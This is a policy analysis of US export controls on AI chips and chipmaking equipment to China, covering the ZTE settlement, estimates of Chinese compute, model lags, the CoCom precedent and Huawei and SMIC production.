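The terms made it fairly safe for ZTE to comply. ZTE had broken a written agreement, so it knew what it was accused of, and the settlement listed what it had to do and when the ban would end. The US promise to end the ban was still open to doubt, because the Senate voted in June to restore it and Congress dropped the measure only in July. ZTE faced a new ban if it broke the rules again, which gave its new managers a reason to obey and Washington a reason to leave them alone if they did.

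Beijing's consent also mattered. State-owned companies held a large share of ZTE's main shareholder, and Xi had asked Trump to help the company. Neither government treated the dismissed managers as essential to China's security. Their replacements had to obey American export law, but they did not have to give up a product or stop any research. A compliance team could check the company's records to see whether they were obeying the law.

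A state has nobody above it who can dismiss its leaders and keep the rest of the government running. The nearest equivalent in China is the party's elite, which pushed out two general secretaries in the 1980s, Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang, over its own disputes about reform and protest. But dismissing a leader because Washington demanded it would give a foreign government a veto over China's politics, and the next leader could face the same demand.

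Even at company level, the United States would struggle to force a leading Chinese AI developer to replace its managers, as it did with ZTE. ZTE's whole business depended on the supplies it lost, and it could get all of them back. When the United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, the company had stockpiled parts and designed many of its own chips, and it survived. Chinese AI companies already work under American restrictions and have begun to buy Chinese chips, so a further ban would take less from them than it took from ZTE. Washington could offer more chips in return for new managers, but it would then be supplying the AI programme it wanted to restrain.

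## How far have chip controls slowed Chinese AI?

ZTE regained access to its suppliers by meeting the terms of a written settlement. Chinese AI companies cannot get the American chip controls lifted this way, because the officials who wrote the controls wanted to keep compute out of China whatever Chinese leaders did in return. The controls are a form of technology denial, so their success depends on how much compute Chinese developers have gone without and how much that has delayed their models.

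### Aims and rules

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Its earlier policy had been to stay only a couple of generations ahead. Three weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first broad controls on AI chips, saying that China was using such technology to build advanced weapons and commit human rights abuses.

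The controls' two aims, preserving the American lead and limiting military use, have to be assessed with different evidence. The controls could achieve the first and still do little for the second, because an army can use a model that is six months old and needs few chips to run it for a few thousand soldiers.

Later rules had similar purposes. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) interprets the global rule of January 2025 as an attempt to keep frontier model training in the United States and trusted partner countries, and to tie other countries to American AI infrastructure before China could offer an alternative. BIS (2026) said its November rule had the narrower purpose of stopping companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries.

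| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence needed for chips that exceed limits on both calculating speed and data exchange | Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800, which exchange data more slowly |
| October 2023 | New limits that depend mainly on calculating speed | Sales of the A800 and H800 end; Nvidia designs the much slower H20 |
| January 2025 | Caps on AI chip exports to most countries (the "AI Diffusion Rule") | The Trump administration abandons the rule in May 2025 and formally rescinds it in November 2026 |
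| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | Sales stop; President Trump allows licensed sales in August |
| December 2025 | Trump clears the faster H200 for China, with a 25% fee to the US government | BIS begins case-by-case review of applications in January 2026 |
| November 2026 | Licence needed for advanced chips going to five more countries, and for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | Existing providers have about three months to apply |

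Since 2023 the main limit has been based on a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit was 4,800, and the H20 has a TPP of about 2,400. The 2022 rule did little to reduce calculating speed, since the A800 and H800 calculated about as fast as the chips they replaced.

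The November 2026 rule also sets its threshold in TPP. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). They also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was a service outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

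### How much compute can Chinese companies reach?

Nobody publishes a full count of the AI chips that Chinese companies use, so analysts piece one together from company accounts, court cases and reports about data centres. They convert the various chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. One of the more detailed counts comes from an April 2026 article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

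| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Diverted to China in breach of the controls | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

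A second ChinaTalk author worked from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten. It is about 14% of the 20 million that the world's leading chip designers had sold by then.

About 400,000 of the 460,000 H100-equivalents that China bought legally came from chips that Nvidia and AMD had redesigned to fit the controls. Some 1.5 million H20s accounted for half of the 460,000. The H100-equivalent measure understates what those H20s can do. An H20 calculates at 15% of the H100's speed, but it moves data in and out of memory very quickly, which matters a great deal when a finished model is answering questions. ChinaTalk calls it arguably better than the H100 for that job. A limit on calculating speed therefore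 hinders training more than deployment.

Rented compute is just as important to the largest companies. Carnegie Endowment researchers concluded in May 2026 that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The distance should matter little, although ChinaTalk's April article doubted that chips so far away could support large training runs. The chips in a cluster constantly exchange data with one another, but engineers in Beijing only have to send instructions and receive results.

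By November ChinaTalk had changed its view. Its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of all their compute, but a third of what they could use to train frontier models, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters. That third equals 1.2 million H100s, roughly as much compute as the American developer Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Nearly all the rented capacity that analysts can trace to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia, which makes it relatively easy to restrict.

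Estimates of diversion vary more. Epoch AI, a research group in San Francisco, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. Epoch's median is about a third of China's total compute, twice the 16% in ChinaTalk's table. Much of the difference arises because Epoch's total appears to include only chips inside China, while ChinaTalk's also includes rented chips. Without rented chips, ChinaTalk's share would rise to 25%.

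In a newer estimate from October 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, expected Chinese companies to have 4.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, about 24% of them rented abroad and 22% smuggled. *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026), a Korean news article, reports that the institute also forecast 8.8 million by the end of 2027 if policy did not change, with the number rented abroad rising from 1 million to 2.8 million. On these figures, almost half of Chinese developers' compute comes from chips that the controls were meant to keep from them.

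These totals probably overstate how much compute Chinese developers can use. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) found that China was short of advanced capacity in July 2026, while some of its weaker chips sat underused because of incompatible software and poor scheduling. A developer who needs 10,000 fast chips in one cluster gets little help from small groups of slow ones around the country.

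### Licences and deliveries

Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the sale of 879,000 AI chips to Chinese companies, according to licensing records in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Applicants had asked to sell 3.4 million, most of them H200s, which calculate as fast as H100s. The applications therefore covered more compute than all of China had in ChinaTalk's April count. Some applications may have overlapped or been speculative, but they suggest Chinese companies would have bought far more chips than they could get.

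Hardly any of the approved chips seem to have arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records are marked "Approved, not shipped". Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that none had reached a buyer by May. It also reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Both governments contributed to this, as part of a wider bargain over trade.

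Licences are therefore a badly misleading measure of China's supply. If all 879,000 chips had arrived, they would have given China nearly twice as much compute as all its earlier legal purchases combined.

The approvals also fit poorly with the aim of limiting military use. About 31% of the chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of companies it alleges have military backing. The Commerce Department replies that its January 2026 rule added significant national security requirements, including independent testing of the chips in the United States and compliance procedures for the buyers. Such checks may show who holds a chip, but it is much harder to find out what a cloud company's customers do with it.

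### From a shortage to a delay

A shortage of compute becomes a delay because compute normally keeps growing. If it grows by the same factor every year, a rival with too little reaches each level later than it otherwise would have. The length of the delay is

**delay in years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly growth)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the compute ratio is the compute the rival would have had without the controls divided by the compute it has. If Chinese companies have a quarter of the compute they would have had, and compute grows fivefold a year, the delay is ln(4) / ln(5) = 0.86 years, or about 10 months.

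The table gives delays in months for other values.

| Compute ratio | Growth of 1.9 times a year | Growth of 5 times a year | Growth of 14 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 26 | 10 | 6 |
| 16 | 52 | 21 | 13 |

The first growth rate is roughly what the Institute for Progress forecasts for China's total compute in 2027. The second, fivefold a year, is close to the rate at which developers have been increasing the compute in their largest training runs. The third adds gains in efficiency. According to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold gain per year, which combines with the fivefold growth in compute to give 14-fold growth.

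If both countries learn the same methods, efficiency gains leave the ratio between their compute unchanged but shorten the delay it causes. A developer with a quarter of its rival's compute is then six months behind in capability, though 10 months behind in chips. Efficiency matters even more when the aim is to keep a rival from one particular dangerous capability. A developer with a quarter of the compute needed would reach that capability in 16 months without buying another chip, because the requirement would have halved twice by then.

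A fixed ratio is also a simplification. Because old chips keep running, the controls reduce the growth of the rival's compute more than its existing stock. If compute grew threefold a year under the controls instead of fivefold, the rival would reach 25 times its original compute 11 months late, and 125 times 17 months late.

Training and deployment compete for the same chips, so the total can also hide how much a shortage harms either one. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips for training and research and 40% to serve customers. If it loses half its chips but keeps serving everyone, training and research are left with 10% of the original number. At fivefold growth a year, this sixfold cut causes a delay of 13 months, while the formula gives only five months for the company as a whole. If the company instead turned customers away to protect its training, its models would arrive nearly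 on time but fewer people could use them. If it publishes the weights, other companies can supply some of the chips to run the models.

Analysts can also use the Institute for Progress forecast to estimate the effects of specific decisions. These figures combine all of China's compute into one pool.

| Change | Compute | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| All 879,000 licensed chips arrive by the end of 2026 | 5.5 million instead of 4.6 million | 3 months earlier |
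| Rented compute stays at 1 million through 2027 | 7.0 million instead of 8.8 million | 4 months later |
| All rented compute disappears by the end of 2027 | 6.0 million instead of 8.8 million | 7 months later |

ChinaTalk's title puts the effect of the November rule at six months, based on a more elaborate model that counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. In that model, every 10% of China's rented compute that the rule stops delays China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so a six-month delay would require stopping somewhat more than half. The rule exempts compute used only for recommender systems, such as those that pick the next video to show, and ByteDance could keep a great deal of its rented compute if that exemption is read generously. The title describes the six months as "AI lead", but the model measures compute, and ChinaTalk expects a smaller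 difference in capability.

Sales policy could matter more than any of these. An earlier Institute for Progress calculation compared two policies for 2026. With a ban on all AI chip sales to China and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much new compute as China that year. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a cut-down version of its newer Blackwell chips, the ratio would be under four. If compute grows fivefold a year, the difference between the two ratios equals more than 15 months of growth, provided the ratios last. But nobody has been able to stop the smuggling, and Washington has not approved the B30A.

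### How far behind are Chinese models?

By most measurements, Chinese AI models trail American ones by less than the gap in chips would suggest. In January 2026 Epoch reported that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It had earlier estimated that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were about three months behind the best models of any kind. A newer Institute for Progress study, as reported in the Russian ServerNews article *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, put the American lead at about 6.5 months, even though the United States had around 16 times as much compute for training.

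According to the institute's analysis, a 16-fold advantage should have produced a lead of about 13 months. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the institute credits distillation with recovering roughly half of that lead. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one, so it gets some of the benefit of compute that someone else paid for. The 13-month figure matches the last column of the delay table, which suggests that the institute also allows for efficiency gains.

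Because the formula is logarithmic, halving a 13-month delay means cutting the ratio from 16 to about four, so distillation would have to help as much as quadrupling China's training compute. That is a large effect to infer from two uncertain estimates. If the true compute ratio were eight, the expected lead would be about 10 months, and distillation would account for closing only a third of it. The rest of the catch-up could equally come from good engineering or uncounted smuggled chips.

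The gap also depends on what people ask the models to do. On Arena, a website where users choose the better of two anonymous answers, the top American model scored 1,503 in March 2026 and the top Chinese one 1,464, according to Heffernan. A difference of 39 points means that users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Commentators call this a gap of 2.7%, but that percentage is misleading because Arena's scale has no meaningful zero.

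Tests of harder tasks show larger gaps. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that the best American model it tested solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the controls, so an outside check is useful. A joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, found it significantly weaker than the newest American models in cyber capabilities. American officials worry more about cyber skills than about how well a model chats, so this comparison is probably more relevant to the controls than the Arena scores.

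Despite such results, many people in Washington still talk as if China were about to catch up. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the past year's evaluations consistently put Chinese models behind, and that anxiety leads people to mistake China's ambitions for achievements.

Chinese developers say that compute is holding them back. Egan quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the company's problem was never money but "bans on shipments of advanced chips". In late 2026, a person familiar with Moonshot said that losing all its overseas compute could lengthen the gap between the company's flagship models from about six months to over a year (Lin, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*). These statements are good evidence that the companies want more chips. But a company that hopes for government help, or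 has to explain a late model, has a reason to blame the controls, and the Moonshot figure is a prediction.

### Why these gaps don't measure the controls

It would be most useful to compare the gap before and after the controls. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first rules, so the race to build such models has taken place almost entirely under controls. The early rules were also weak. Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 until October 2023 and use it for years afterwards, so a lag measured in 2024 or 2025 is little evidence of what strict controls would do.

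Even without export controls, China would probably have had less compute than the United States, because its companies spend much less. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five largest American cloud and technology companies would spend about $764 billion on infrastructure in 2026, compared with $102 billion for four large Chinese ones. In congressional testimony in April 2026, Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, named access to capital as well as compute among the constraints on Chinese companies.

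If compute were proportional to spending, the American advantage would be about 7.5 to one. The estimated advantage in training compute is 16 to one, roughly twice as large. With compute growing fivefold a year, a factor of two equals five or six months of growth. This is only a rough guide to the effect of the controls. The true effect could be larger, because Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought better chips. It could also be smaller, because the spending figures cover much more than training, and Chinese companies may devote a larger share of their chips to serving customers.

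Public comparisons can also understate the American lead. Chinese developers often publish their models soon after training, while an American company may keep its best system private for months because of safety concerns or a shortage of chips. Distillation and smuggling, on the other hand, let Chinese models improve despite the controls.

The gap suggests that the controls have so far set China's best public models back by at most about seven months on average, unless China would have taken the lead without them. The true effect is probably smaller, because China's lower spending and later start must explain some of the gap. The controls may have had a larger effect on how many people and businesses those models can serve, but no one has measured that nearly as well.

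### Does efficiency cancel out the controls?

DeepSeek is the favourite example on both sides of this argument. It released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, just over four months after OpenAI's o1. R1 performed about as well as o1 and apparently used much less compute. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but argues that they did not stop DeepSeek from producing a highly competitive model, because the company made better use of memory and synthetic training data.

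Egan replies that R1's efficiency fits the usual trend and that following others takes fewer resources than leading. But the trend alone can't explain a large saving. If the compute requirement halves every eight months, it falls by only about 30% in four months. The rest has to come from DeepSeek's own engineering or from what it learned from others. Egan notes that many people believe DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, perhaps by distillation. If it did, R1 shows how fast a follower can copy, but not that DeepSeek could have reached the frontier first.

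R1 is also weak evidence that developers can do without good chips. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800s for about two months. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule, but it calculates roughly as fast as the H100. Chinese developers may have used even better chips for newer models. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports a November 2026 post on X by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States bars the export of those chips to China. If DePue is right, the quality of those models is poor evidence of what Chinese developers could do under a strict embargo.

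The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, makes the strongest claims for the controls. Its *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) argues that the controls' designers wanted to slow and degrade China's frontier AI, so good Chinese models don't mean the controls have failed. It treats smuggling as further proof that the controls work, since buyers pay large markups for chips without warranties.

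High prices show that chips are scarce, but FDD also describes smuggled chips as arriving in small, irregular batches that are hard to use for training. Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is difficult to reconcile with that description, although many small batches can add up to a large total. FDD's argument may also be impossible to refute, because it counts both a chip shortage and a black market that relieves it as signs that the controls are working.

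To show that the controls have slowed Chinese AI, their supporters need evidence that Chinese developers with more chips would have produced better models sooner, or served many more users. Evidence that chips are scarce is only the first step. Critics such as Chatham House need to show that better methods help Chinese developers more than American ones. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so American companies can use them too, on far more chips. Critics could also show that extra compute no longer adds much capability, but American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the assumption that it does.

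Chatham House argues more convincingly that a country can gain a great deal from spreading smaller models through its economy. Such models can run on weaker chips, including many that China makes itself. Using them widely would reduce the economic cost of the controls to China, but would not help a Chinese company train the most capable model in the world.

The November 2026 rule could help settle the dispute, because it affects Chinese developers unequally. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Lin quotes, says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on Nvidia chips rented abroad, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its chips. If access to compute matters as much as FDD believes, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind the other two once the rule takes effect. If their release dates and test results hardly change, and they have not found other American chips, Chatham House's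 case will look much stronger.

American companies have complicated this test by acting against distillation at the same time. Chan told Lin that the action against distillation would have the quicker effect, because distillation helps to refine models between major releases, while losing rented compute would hurt the large training runs for the next generation. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was due in November 2026 and was already late by the 26th, a week after the new rule took effect. One source told Reuters that the rule could delay it into 2027. But some existing providers can keep renting to Chinese companies until 17 February 2027 while they seek permission, so the rule probably didn't cause Zhipu to miss its November date.

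## What makes the effects of controls last or fade?

The November 2026 rule should leave Chinese developers with somewhat less compute next year, but a control's effect changes as people react to it. The target learns to make the restricted goods itself. Suppliers elsewhere fill its orders, exporters lobby to recover lost sales, and officials add so many items to the control list that they struggle to enforce it. A control can also hurt more after a year or two than at first, once buyers who saw it coming have used up their stockpiles.

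### CoCom and the Toshiba machines

The main precedent is the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc. In 1949 the United States and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which Japan later joined. Members met in Paris to agree on lists of goods with military uses, such as computers and machine tools, that they would not sell to the bloc. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and its members closed it in 1994.

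*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025, Texas National Security Review) draws three lessons from the Cold War export controls on the Soviet Union. The control lists kept growing, which weakened enforcement and encouraged suppliers to defect. The Soviet Union got key technologies anyway. The controls also caused bitter quarrels among allies, even though conditions for cooperation were better than they are today.

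The best-known breach involved Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm. The Soviets wanted computer-controlled milling machines that could shape ship propellers precisely. Toshiba Machine at first refused to supply them, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment. The French government later said that the French machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits. The Japanese and Norwegian equipment went to a shipyard in Leningrad. In 1987, American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had advanced propellers that made the submarines much quieter and harder for NATO to track. The US Senate voted to bar Toshiba from the American market for at least two years, and the company's chairman and president resigned within hours, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences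 the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026).

One supplier's cheating had persuaded another that obeying the rules was pointless. The punishment was severe, but it came after the shipyard had received its machines.

CoCom's lists grew because armies draw on civilian industry, and military goods became harder to separate from civilian ones as weapons came to depend on electronics. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington pressed its partners to restrict even ordinary personal computers. Presidents used the controls to protest against the trial of a dissident and the crisis in Poland, and members of Congress publicised any Western sale that seemed to have helped the Soviet army. Meanwhile, governments asked for exceptions, which ran into the thousands each year during the détente of the 1970s. One allowed an American company to sell machines for making precision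 ball bearings, and the sale probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

The United States has also expanded its controls on China. In October 2023 it extended licensing to another 43 countries to stop Chinese subsidiaries and middlemen from buying there. In December 2024 it added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and the fast memory that AI chips need. American officials say a buyer can set up a shell company within days, while investigators may need years to expose it. A company on the Commerce Department's restricted list can also sell the affected part of its business. Huawei did this in 2020, when it sold its phone brand Honor to a Chinese government consortium. The department did not list Honor, so the brand escaped the restrictions on Huawei (Rogowsky 2026, *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge*).

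Lind and Mastanduno treat this growth mainly as a sign of decay, but some additions make a control stronger. The 2022 rules left out fast memory, so Chinese firms could import huge amounts of it, but it is now the scarcest part of a Chinese AI chip. Only three companies outside China make it, so officials can watch them more easily than the thousands of shops they had to watch to control personal computers.

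### How much of the Soviet lag was CoCom's doing?

The Soviet Union remained years behind in microelectronics despite a vast effort to steal Western technology. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to obtain foreign technology. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. The US Defense Department used documents leaked from the KGB to calculate that this effort had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

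It is harder to say how much of the lead came from the embargo. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to a lead of two to five years in electronics. The department's later figure for the same decade was much higher, so even the size of the lead is uncertain. The economist Philip Hanson concluded in 1981 that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power.

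The Soviet chemical industry offers a rough comparison, because Western firms could legally sell it a good deal of equipment. Hanson found that it came to depend on these imports and did not learn to replace them. At one plant, the managers made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to tell the operator to use both hands and turn it three times counterclockwise. If an industry with legal access to Western equipment stayed backward, the embargo cannot have been the main cause of the wider Soviet lag. Soviet managers risked missing their production quotas if they tried a new method. When engineers copied a Western chip plant, the West had usually moved on to newer technology by the time they finished.

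CoCom's export controls probably added a few years to a technological lag that the Soviet economic system would have produced anyway. Lind and Mastanduno therefore expect less from the controls on China, whose companies are good at absorbing foreign technology and now supply about 80% of the world's lithium-ion batteries. They also point out that the Soviet Union threatened NATO for decades despite its lag. China's armed forces could likewise make do with older AI models.

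Controls have an advantage with AI that they lacked with most Cold War technology, because AI developers need chips in large numbers. The Soviets could learn a lot from one stolen chip design, and their missiles needed few chips. Chinese developers already know how to train large models, but they need tens of thousands of chips for each large cluster, so smuggling a sample doesn't help them.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, nearly 40 governments restricted exports of chips, electronics and machine tools to it, but Ukrainian investigators kept finding Western chips in Russian missiles and drones. Many had come through traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Russia has had to pay more and wait longer for chips, but its weapons mostly use modest numbers of cheap, common ones, which are very hard to control. Russia could also buy from China, which makes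 a wide range of electronics, whereas China has no comparable supplier of advanced AI chips.

### Can China make its own AI chips?

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is the country's most advanced chip manufacturer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Huawei's best current chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips in 2026, most of them far faster than Huawei's. Huawei's output will match the computing power of about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's that of about 23 million, so Huawei will add just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

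Even this output depends on parts that Huawei may soon run out of. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that it can fetch data quickly. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before the American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026 and estimates Huawei's production this year as follows.

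| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch estimates that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone. That estimate may be too low because it leaves out the slower memory that half of Huawei's chips use this year. Adding those 750,000 chips to the 240,000 with Chinese HBM gives 990,000 chips, equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, or 2% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's published plans do not include more chips with slower memory, but the company could change its plans if HBM stayed scarce.

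Huawei also used foreign processors. In 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled over 2.9 million processor dies made by TSMC (The Decoder, *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*). A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating, and an Ascend 910C contains two. SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out within nine months.

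SMIC can make replacements, but they are worse and take longer to make. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its next chips. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes around eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*). SMIC also gets substantially fewer working chips from each wafer.

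Chinese state media give a more positive account. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* reports that SMIC could process the equivalent of 1.12 million eight-inch wafers a month in September 2026, up 10% in a year. Most of that capacity makes older chips for products such as cars and appliances. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC's advanced lines would handle 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. If those are the usual 12-inch wafers, they equal 135,000 eight-inch ones, or about 12% of SMIC's total.

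Other Chinese designers add less to China's AI chip supply than their targets suggest, because they compete with Huawei for the same factories and memory. Cambricon, for example, hopes to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* notes that SMIC would have to find capacity for them alongside orders from Huawei and other important customers.

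The quality of Chinese chips matters most for training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but had to go back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. It is now training its next flagship model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a November 2026 Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. A strong V5 would show that Huawei's chips and software can support frontier training, but not that Huawei can make enough chips.

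### Why equipment controls may last longer

China's factories are short of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. These lithography machines project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. ASML's best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Netherlands, under heavy American pressure, blocked the first sale of one to China in 2019, and ASML has never shipped one there. Chinese factories instead use ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expose each layer of the chip several times. This produces fairly advanced chips, but it is slow and expensive, and each extra exposure can introduce errors.

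Epoch does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Until then, SMIC probably could not make chips any denser than those TSMC was making in 2020. According to the Wall Street Journal report, China is at least 10 years behind in making the best chips.

Equipment controls have practical advantages over chip controls. A few AI chips fit in a shoebox, but an advanced lithography machine fills a room and needs the maker's engineers to install it. Only one company, ASML, sells EUV machines. A chip works without Nvidia's help after the sale, but a lithography machine needs spare parts, software updates and skilled maintenance for as long as it runs. The supplier therefore keeps some influence over the buyer. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), Chinese factories would get fewer working chips within 12 to 18 months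 without ASML's maintenance.

But a mistake in equipment controls also lasts longer than one in chip controls, because a machine can make chips for decades, while a smuggled chip adds only its own compute. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of DUV lithography machines between 2024 and early 2026. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC now have enough for three years of expansion, so banning new sales to them would have little effect before 2029. Ending maintenance would take effect sooner, but it might also drive Chinese engineers to take the machines apart and copy them.

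The effects of memory controls may fade sooner. CXMT is already making HBM, and SemiAnalysis expects it to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Epoch estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, but only 11 times as much in 2028. By then, weaker processors will account for almost as much of Huawei's gap with Nvidia as the shortage of memory.

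### Did the controls cause China's push for self-sufficiency?

The Chinese government was trying to build a domestic chip industry long before the October 2022 controls, though critics often say the controls forced it to. It created a national chip investment fund in 2014. In 2015 it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan whose aims included making 70% of core components and materials at home by 2025. The United States restricted sales to Huawei only in 2019 and to the wider chip industry in 2022 (Lee 2026, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*).

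Spending rose after the controls. The national fund had 139 billion yuan in its first phase, 204 billion in its second (2019) and 344 billion, or about $48 billion, in its third (2024). It grew by 47% between the first two phases and by 69% between the last two. The faster growth fits the claim that the controls mattered, but the second phase also followed American action against ZTE and Huawei, so only the first phase was free of that influence. Lind and Mastanduno add that the latest phase concentrates on lithography and chip design software, both of which the United States and its allies restrict.

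Six months after the first broad rules, Engelke and Weinstein (2023) judged in *Assessing China's approach to technological competition with the United States* that the rules had "almost certainly" led China to put more emphasis on self-sufficiency. That is plausible, although they drew on a private workshop of experts and officials and had little time to see what China would do.

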